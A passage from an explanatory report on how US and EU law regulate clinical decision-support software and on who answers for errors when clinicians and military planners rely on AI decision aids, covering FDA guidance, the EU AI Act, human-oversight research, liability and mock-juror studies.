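The inputs criterion alone keeps mammography and colonoscopy software under regulation, while software that gives written diagnostic advice may be exempt, even though that advice often takes longer to check. The type of data is therefore a poor guide to how easily a clinician can catch a mistake. Regulation also depends on how often a measurement is taken. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device.

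To meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the aid is for, which inputs it needs, how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The aid should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing or looks wrong. FDA considers aids for urgent decisions unable to meet this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice.

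The statute requires the software to be "intended for the purpose of enabling" review, so a developer has to make review possible but does not have to show that clinicians do it. FDA adds only that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their product meets the criterion.

Software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device is never exempt from regulation. Congress also lets the health secretary, after giving notice and taking comments, end the exemption for a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

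### Kidney failure, sepsis and mammogram follow-up

FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, or permanent kidney failure. The program meets the first two criteria because it uses the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record. It meets the recommendations criterion because it gives the doctor a list of options instead of one directive. It also meets the independent-review criterion because it names the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient matches their conditions and indicates any missing data. In addition, the decision is not urgent, and FDA expects the doctor to have the time and training to understand the guidelines.

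Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. It may use the same kinds of information as the kidney software, but it fails the recommendations criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output. It also fails the independent review criterion because it supports an urgent decision. If it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, it may fail the inputs criterion too. Epic's sepsis model and TREWS both resemble FDA's description.

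An aid can also count as a device solely because it fails the independent review criterion. FDA describes software that suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the rest of her record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the decision is not urgent. The software is still a device because it does not adequately disclose which information it uses, how the training and test data differed, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Since the criterion concerns how well the developer explains the advice, the developer might make the software exempt by disclosing this information, without changing the model. FDA would not check the accuracy of the exempt version before sale.

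A language model is harder to classify. It can write reasons for its diagnosis, and a doctor can compare them with a guideline, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A developer would also have trouble showing that an answer came from what FDA calls "well-understood and accepted sources" if the model learned from a large mix of text. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that software might use, and does not settle these questions.

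### FDA's 2022 and 2026 guidance

FDA published its first final guidance on the four criteria in September 2022. It replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a small correction. Neither version is legally binding. In the commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They note that FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

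The table compares the new version with the 2022 text of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list, and when the decision is urgent | Increases when the decision is urgent; no warning about single answers |
| One specific recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
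| Risk score for a particular disease | Makes the software a device | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the recommendations and independent-review criteria | Fail the independent-review criterion |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

Both versions define automation bias and its two kinds of error in the same words. In 2022, FDA used the concept mainly to explain why a single answer could direct a clinician's judgment instead of supporting it. In 2026, it moved the discussion to the independent-review criterion and dropped the sentence about single answers.

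Under FDA's 2022 position, if a patient has only one sensible treatment, a developer could meet the recommendations criterion by adding poor alternatives to the list, which would waste the doctor's time and might lead to a worse choice. A ranked list can also steer a doctor towards its first entry, yet FDA has accepted ranked lists in both versions.

But the new policy depends on whether only one option is clinically appropriate, and, as the National Law Review points out, FDA does not explain how it will judge that. Some of FDA's own examples fit this condition poorly, such as software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several suitable drugs. The condition is also least useful when the software is wrong. If the software presents a single diagnosis because it has overlooked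 another, the doctor sees the same confident answer as she would if there were no alternative.

FDA calls its decision not to enforce the rules "enforcement discretion". For developers, the immediate result is much the same as an exemption, but their legal position is less secure. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that FDA can withdraw its discretion for one product or a whole category if it decides that patients need more protection. Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why FDA chose enforcement discretion instead of reading the recommendations criterion more broadly.

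FDA's policy on risk scores depends heavily on how far ahead they predict. FDA will not enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart attacks and other cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a webinar for developers, explains that the 24-hour version does not meet the independent review criterion. FDA also accepts a score that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It gives no cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days, so it is unclear how it would treat a score that predicts events a week ahead.

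Lawyers disagree about how far the revision goes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental" in its subtitle. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Both views are reasonable, because little changes for the maker of a sepsis alarm, while the maker of a long-range risk score can now sell it without following the device rules that would have applied under the 2022 guidance. The first Epic sepsis model's record suggests that developers' own validation may not be enough.

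Under the new guidance, developers' explanations should start with the information most relevant to the decision and avoid overloading the clinician. Clinicians are more likely to read a short explanation than twenty pages about training data, but a short one may leave out the detail that would have revealed a mistake. Gonzalez and Newberger also expect companies to welcome the chance to keep more of their methods secret.

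FDA's 2026 discussion of automation bias cites only one source, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. Later experiments found that wrong advice misleads radiologists and physicians even outside emergencies. FDA is right that urgency makes advice harder to check, but clinicians may not check it even when a decision isn't urgent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law exempts fewer decision aids from medical device regulation than US law does. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, includes drug interaction warnings in its examples of exempt software. In the EU, a clinician's ability to review the advice does not by itself exempt the software.

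The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry association wanted the high-risk requirements to apply through existing device law instead of as a second set of rules, but EU lawmakers rejected this in their May 2026 agreement. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* interprets the agreement as settling the question.

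Article 14 of the Act, in its 2024 wording, covers human oversight. Its first paragraph requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A tired doctor accepting every suggestion is a foreseeable case, although the Act does not give this example.

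Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For example, the maker of a tool like AI Consult could build in a red message that clinicians must acknowledge, and could tell clinics to train staff in when to reject it.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

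| What overseers must be able to do | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance | Know roughly how many sepsis cases the alert misses, and notice a sudden rise in alerts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recognise that a diagnosis may seem convincing because the software suggested it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know how often women with the highest mammogram risk score have cancer |
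| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a woman for tests despite a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch off a faulty alert and have nurses resume their own checks |

The Act names automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The US statute is less direct and only describes the behaviour that Congress wanted to avoid. But the Act's duty concerns awareness, which did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's 2000 experiment, so a provider could fulfil it without reducing one of the two types of error that automation bias causes.

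The power to override is also easy to provide on paper, because a doctor can ignore almost any aid that only recommends. Whether she overrides the aid when it is wrong depends more on whether she understands its limits and notices the error. The power to stop matters most for systems that act by themselves, but it is useful in hospitals too. The University of Michigan, for example, paused its sepsis alerts in 2020. A safe state then requires that staff know the alerts are off, because they might otherwise take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well.

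The Act's strictest oversight rule, in the fifth paragraph, applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Deployers generally may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. No such rule applies to medical aids, so under the Act one doctor's review of a cancer diagnosis can be enough.

### Hospitals' duties and the delay to 2028

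Article 26 requires deployers, which include hospitals and clinics, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

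These duties fill a gap in the US test, which covers the product but not the workplace. A hospital would violate Article 26 if it assigned oversight to a junior doctor who lacked the authority to reject the software's advice, however well the provider had explained the system. But the article does not specify how much time counts as support, or require hospitals to measure how often staff catch wrong advice. The logs may not help measure this, because they need not record what the doctor thought before an alert appeared.

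Hospitals and developers have been given more time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It created two new dates for the high-risk duties:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as AI in recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, including medical devices

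AI medical devices must normally meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements by 2 August 2028. This is a one-year delay, because the original Act gave such products until 2 August 2027, although a MedTech Europe newsletter describes it as a two-year delay from August 2026. Some hospital software may have to comply sooner, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The later date may not apply to a triage aid that is also a medical device.

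According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lawmakers postponed the duties so that the necessary standards and support would be ready. This is a fair reason, because engineers can't easily test a product against a phrase like "effectively overseen". European device law still applies to these products in the meantime, but patients will wait longer for rules that explicitly address automation bias.

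The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So a system sold to civilian hospitals does not become exempt just because an army hospital also buys it. Software designed only to sort battlefield casualties could be exempt, although its errors might also kill patients.

### Standards for design, evaluation and hospital use

IEC 62366-1, an international standard for the usability of medical devices, gives developers a process for finding dangerous mistakes in use before a device is sold. Developers describe the intended users, patients and setting, then identify the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm. They improve the design through repeated tests and run a final evaluation in which representative users carry out those tasks. The standard's term "use error" covers both failures to act (omission errors) and wrong actions (commission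 errors).

The result depends on which situations the developer tests. A test of oversight has to include cases in which the software suggests a wrong diagnosis or leaves a tumour unmarked. Small tests have another limit. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users for the final evaluation. If 10% of clinicians would make a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 makes it is

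1 − 0.9^15 = 0.79

Such a test would usually reveal that the error can happen, but it could not measure reliably how often it happens.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the next stage, when clinicians first use an AI decision aid with real patients. An international group of experts wrote this checklist for reporting these early studies, with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe who used the system and how much training they had, what errors occurred, and how they changed the software during the study. They should also report how often users agreed with the advice, and when and why they did not follow it.

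The DECIDE-AI checklist covers information such as Penda Health's account of how it moved AI Consult's check to an earlier point in the visit. But it governs only what researchers report and doesn't set required results. Researchers who use it should report agreement with correct and incorrect advice separately wherever they can establish which was which.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that applies once a hospital has bought an aid. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the coalition's members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements, which are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality checks, reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The two organizations ask hospitals to check an aid's performance in their own setting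 and to keep monitoring it. This is sensible because the threshold for Epic's sepsis model varied widely between health systems.

The guidance also encourages hospitals to report safety events confidentially to independent organisations, so that others can learn from them. This resembles the repository of AI errors that the National Academies committee proposed for the US military. However, the guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it. A small hospital may also lack the staff to test software that a large supplier updates several times a year.

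A 2024 US federal rule known as HTI-1 requires suppliers of certified electronic health record software to make available 31 facts about each predictive aid they supply. These include its intended use, the data behind it, how well it performed in tests, how the supplier checked it for fairness, and when it should not be used. The requirement took effect in January 2025 and covers predictive aids whether or not they are medical devices.

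In December 2025, the office that wrote the rule proposed repealing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider plan to cut regulation of health software. The case for repeal is that producing the information costs money and may not change what clinicians do. A doctor is unlikely to read 31 entries about a risk score during a visit, but the hospital committee that chooses the software could use them to compare products or notice that a supplier had tested a model only on adults. Repeal would remove this information just as FDA is giving developers more freedom to sell risk scores without its review.

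### Will clinicians review the advice?

FDA's exemption depends on the idea that a clinician who can review advice will use her own judgment, and Article 14 gives oversight a similar role. Regulators have some good reasons for relying on clinicians, who are licensed professionals trained in the decisions they make. FDA also expects them to combine a recommendation with other things they know about the patient, some of which the software may not have. Congress wrote the exemption around the software's intended purpose, so FDA cannot simply replace it with a test of how clinicians behave.

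Another, practical reason is that a developer can show a regulator what appears on the screen before sale but does not control how many patients each doctor will see. Doctors could review the same aid's output carefully in one hospital and barely at all in another. Requiring FDA approval for every drug-allergy warning and vaccination reminder would also delay useful tools that carry little risk. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who worry about the 2026 revision, think FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software.

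The weak point is the step from being able to review advice to reviewing it. Suppose a clinician checks a share r of the wrong recommendations she receives, and each check reveals the error with probability k. If she follows all the advice she does not check, her chance of correcting a wrong recommendation is

q = r·k

Better explanations should mainly help a clinician recognize errors in the recommendations she checks. Suppose she checks a quarter of the wrong recommendations and catches 80% of the errors she checks, so she catches 20% of all errors. An excellent explanation that raised the 80% to 95% would increase her overall catch rate only to about 24%. Doubling the share she checks would increase it to 40%. These figures are invented, but a disclosure rule cannot achieve much if clinicians seldom look at what the developer discloses.

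The experiments suggest that people often do not check the advice they are given. The students in the 1999 flight simulation followed most of the wrong directives, although they could have caught every one by checking their gauges. But the physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses, even though they paid no extra attention to the AI's explanations. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also overruled many of the software's strongest warnings. Clinicians seem most likely to catch an error when they have already formed a view or when the advice is extreme. The regulators' assumption is therefore sometimes correct, but too optimistic as a general rule.

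FDA accepts that a clinician with too little time will not review advice properly, but it judges time by how urgent the decision is, not by how busy the clinician is. Choosing a long-term treatment for arthritis is not urgent, but a doctor who sees 25 patients a day and spends four minutes checking one recommendation for each needs an extra 100 minutes. At the Nairobi clinics, where a visit typically lasted 11 minutes, a four-minute check would take up more than a third of the visit. A developer can therefore honestly state that the intended user has enough time, even if the hospital's appointment schedule doesn't allow it.

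## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

A doctor who has no time to check a decision aid's advice will usually still have to answer for following it, because she made the final decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) supports the principle that clinicians should have both the authority to decide and accountability for the result. Suppliers of military software also say the user is responsible. Louis Mosley of Palantir said that "responsibility always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

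This position has practical advantages. A patient's family knows whom to ask for an explanation, and no court can punish software. The position is fair as long as the person who makes the final decision could realistically have made a different one.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure she barely controlled. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

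One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had put off fixing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks, yet journalists blamed human error in early headlines.

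She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. But investigators found that the driver had been distracted by her phone, so an operator can be at fault and still take more than her share of the blame.

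Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and months of inquiries had traced it to the machine before the accidents became public.

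The Patriot tactical director fits Elish's description well, because the Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort a missile that the director had not meant to fire. Minab fits less well. Livingstone reports that former military officials blamed "humans — not AI", which protects the software's reputation. But no individual operator has publicly taken the blame, and "humans" could mean the people who maintained the database, the planners who used it or the commanders who set the pace.

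Responsibility could also lie with the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call them integrators and argue that they escape notice because people usually blame failures on "design faults" or "user error". Their article concerns decisions to go to war, but its argument also applies to targeting. The analyst's note about the Minab site was in a system that nobody had connected to the main database, and neither the software's designers nor the planners who used it were responsible for that failure.

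### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. Green also found that the policies make flawed software look acceptable because a person seems to be in charge, so agencies and suppliers can avoid accountability for the harm the software causes.

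He would put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and give evidence that the oversight the agency proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, would fail this test because the officers' brief check would have caught few of its mistakes. Public review would be harder for targeting software than for a welfare algorithm, since an army cannot publish how it finds its enemies. A parliamentary committee could examine the test results in secret, but voters would then have to trust the committee.

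A strict version of Green's rule could also keep out useful software. The MASAI trial showed that breast screening with AI found more cancers, but it did not show that radiologists reliably catch the software's mistakes. Rejecting the system for that reason would mean returning to a method that found fewer cancers. A fairer rule would require comparing the whole arrangement, including its oversight, with the one it replaces.

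### Four conditions for effective oversight

Elish and Green both object to giving people a responsibility they cannot meet, but that leaves open how to recognise such cases. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
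- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to stay attentive. Exhaustion or a very dull task can make this impossible.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk and has no other goal that gets in the way.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) is morally responsible. An operator who cannot influence or understand a system is therefore a poor safeguard and, for the same reasons, the wrong person to blame. Someone who meets all three conditions but does not care about the outcome is still responsible, but is not an effective overseer.

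| Condition | Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | Minab targeting staff | Radiologist in the MASAI trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, but for only about a minute | Probably: reviewers could question a target, and commanders could reject it | Yes: she decides whether to recall the woman |
| Epistemic access | No: they had almost no independent information | Disputed: better information existed, but it is unclear who saw it | Mostly: she examines the image herself |
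| Self-control | Probably, though their training had taught them to fire quickly | Unknown: the work was rushed | Mostly, though long runs of normal images may dull her attention |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Unclear: some commanders reportedly put speed before checking | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

The Patriot crew could have held their fire but had no good reason to do so. The people who designed the system and who trained and equipped the crew bear more of the responsibility. The radiologist comes closest to meeting all four conditions, so it is more reasonable to hold her responsible for missing a cancer that is plainly visible in the image. The screening programme still answers for deciding to have one radiologist instead of two read most examinations.

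The Minab column shows a problem with the second condition, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues define it as having sufficient knowledge, but a planner may lack knowledge because he chose not to open a recent satellite image. Excusing him would reward people for not looking. It seems fairer to ask what he could have learned with reasonable effort in the time he had, and then whether he or his commander set that time limit.

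The framework is a philosophical argument supported by psychological research, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given job. An institution can still use it before an accident by checking each condition and fixing what is missing. For example, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control to making the work stimulating, which a rule that only assigns someone to watch a screen would not address.

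### Responsibility under the law of war

The law of war places duties on those who plan an attack as well as on the officer who gives final approval. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so planners must do more than a crew under attack.

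Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A person quoted by The Intercept (2026) said that checking a target means corroborating it with other intelligence and assessing the site and the risk to civilians there as close to real time as possible. Software can make this duty easier to meet, but it can also produce paperwork that only looks like compliance. According to Livingstone, Maven uses the AI model Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who starts from such a draft may correct its reasoning without questioning its facts.

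These precautions protect civilians, so they did not cover the three aircrew killed by Patriot missiles. The family of the US Navy pilot would also have had little chance of suing the government, since US courts generally bar claims for deaths arising from military service. Accountability for the Patriot shootdowns therefore depended mainly on military inquiries.

A careless strike can break the law without anyone committing a crime. A war-crime conviction generally requires intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. An officer who honestly mistook a school for a naval building would probably not be guilty, even if he had checked the target badly. Commanders can punish lesser failings through military discipline, but they may choose not to. The Pentagon punished nobody for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021.

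Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits decision-aid errors poorly because software cannot commit a crime, and if everyone on the staff made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for.

Commanders do answer for their own orders, however, which could matter in the Minab case. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the platform used to develop targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If commanders saw these warnings and went ahead, recklessness is a more plausible charge than an honest mistake. CNN's report does not fit easily with Bloomberg's account of staff who wrongly expected Maven to flag stale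 data, unless the warnings were in another system or reached different people.

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation for their unlawful acts, even if no individual is guilty. Victims may find this hard to enforce. In 1992 a US appeals court rejected a suit by families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and the companies that built Aegis, because the law shields wartime combat activities from such suits. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

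That ruling makes victims of a strike less likely to succeed in suing a company like Palantir, so the company's accountability depends largely on its contract with the government. Palantir says the underlying data is not its responsibility. This makes some sense, because only the intelligence agencies can correct their own classified records. But this division of duties can leave nobody checking the data, and it does not reduce what the state owes the victims.

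In March 2026, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. A contract that makes the government responsible for data has limited use if the government cannot trace which office supplied it.

### Malpractice, hospitals and defective software

Patients have better access to the courts than victims of a military strike. To win a malpractice claim, a patient usually has to show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner and that this caused harm. Following or rejecting an aid's advice does not by itself settle whether the clinician was negligent. The standard may shift as aids become common, because a reasonable radiologist might then be expected to use one and to have a reason for overruling it.

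A hospital is generally liable for negligence by its employees, though many doctors in US hospitals are not employees. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by failing to maintain equipment or supervise staff. A hospital that kept using a sepsis alert after its own data showed it missed most cases could face such a claim. This second kind of liability matters because only the hospital can change staffing, the alert threshold or appointment lengths.

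Product liability concerns the developer. In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Many courts also apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a drug or medical device fulfils its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. The assumption that doctors review advice helps to exempt a developer's software from FDA regulation, and it could also give the developer an argument against liability when a doctor misses an error.

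The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, favours patients more. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient shows that it is likely.

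Under the directive, a developer's liability to the patient is also not reduced when someone else, such as a clinician, contributed to the harm, so the developer has much less to gain financially from arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake. The developer may still be able to recover part of the money from the clinician or hospital under national law.

The patient still has to establish a defect, and a wrong answer is not necessarily one. Every cancer detector misses some tumours, so a court would have to decide what level of safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive also leaves claims against careless doctors and hospitals to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue negligent users and developers of AI, but it withdrew them in 2025. Gitau concludes that the division of responsibility between clinician, developer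 and institution remains unresolved.

### What mock jurors decided

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how AI advice affects jurors' views of a radiologist's mistake. The figures below come from AZmed, which sells radiology software. In the experiment, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

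Participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed when the software had found it (72.9%) than when the software had also missed it (50.0%). For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of each case, so the difference came from what the software had reported.

This gives radiologists a reason to defer to the software. They risk a lawsuit if they dismiss a correct warning, but accepting a false one usually causes only extra tests, and patients seldom sue over those. Suppose software flags 100 scans, of which 10 show a bleed, and a radiologist dismisses 60 of the warnings, including one that was correct. If she had accepted every warning, she would have found one more bleed, and 59 more patients would have had needless follow-up. That might be worthwhile for a brain bleed, but fear of a lawsuit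 also encourages radiologists to accept warnings when a missed finding would do much less harm.

The incentive is weaker when the software flags nothing. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the experiment showed that physicians gain little protection when they and the AI both miss the problem. Fear of liability should therefore encourage commission errors, such as needless recalls, more than omission errors.

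When participants learned that half of the software's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for overruling a correct warning of a brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The share of false alarms can be even higher in real use, as in the MASAI trial, where 72% of the software's strongest warnings did not lead to a cancer diagnosis at screening. Hospitals that measure these rates could help their doctors treat patients and defend their decisions in court.

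Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% thought the duty of care had not been met, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. A second review might not reduce liability when the AI has also missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

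The second review did not help the patient in this scenario, so jurors may have been rewarding visible diligence. A hospital could respond by having radiologists record a judgment before they see the software's output, which would preserve some independence. It could also add a quick second look that mainly produces a record for lawyers. Both would take time, but only the first would likely catch many errors.

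Neither experiment can predict actual verdicts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and many claims settle before trial. Attitudes may change as people get used to AI. The incentive also depends on the country. Sweden, where the MASAI trial took place, compensates patients for avoidable injuries through insurance without requiring them to prove negligence, so its radiologists have less reason to fear overruling the software.

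### In defence of individual responsibility

Spreading responsibility across institutions has its own drawback, because people check less carefully when they expect somebody else to do it. At Minab, the people maintaining the database could rely on the planners to notice old records, the planners could rely on Maven, and the commanders could rely on the planners. If nobody expects to answer personally for a mistake, they all have less reason to open the satellite image. In the laboratory, students who expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid.

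In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. He had the power to withhold the report and was willing to use his own judgment, which no procedure could have guaranteed. But a defence system that depends on having someone like him on every shift is badly designed.

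The false report about a Chinese ship is a stronger case for individual responsibility than the Patriot shootdowns. The analyst chose to use a chatbot, could presumably have read the original intelligence and was not reacting to an incoming missile. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI, though AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing where the data came from. Better rules and tools would have helped, but the command could still reasonably expect an analyst who signs a report to know what supports it.

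Responsibility is unlikely to motivate people who have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had a choice. These results describe how people felt, not how carefully they checked, but they suggest that a person added to approve decisions she cannot influence may not even feel responsible for them.

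Holding one person responsible does not have to excuse anyone else. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility, so a radiologist can answer for ignoring an obvious tumour while her hospital answers for giving her too many scans to read. Courts may have to divide the compensation between them, but finding one party more morally responsible does not make the other less so.

What people must account for also affects whether they check a system's advice. Sterz and colleagues warn that operators who must file a report each time they override a system may accept advice they believe is wrong. Gitau recommends making disagreement easy and having clinicians explicitly confirm the advice they accept. A hospital could go further and ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the clinician agreed with the software, so that clinicians couldn't avoid the paperwork by agreeing.

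## Which ways of combining people and AI reduce errors

Whether a doctor or officer catches a decision aid's mistakes depends partly on how the person and the aid work together, and researchers have tested many arrangements. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 in a meta-analysis. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

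The experiments used different tasks and scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted 370 results to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

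| Experiments | Team compared with the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (such as writing a text) | +0.19, which could be due to chance |
| AI more accurate than the person | −0.54 |
| Person more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |

Reading a mammogram and approving a target are decision tasks, the kind in which teams did worse. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. In one study, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They were better than the AI at identifying birds, with 81% right alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better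 when to trust their own judgment.

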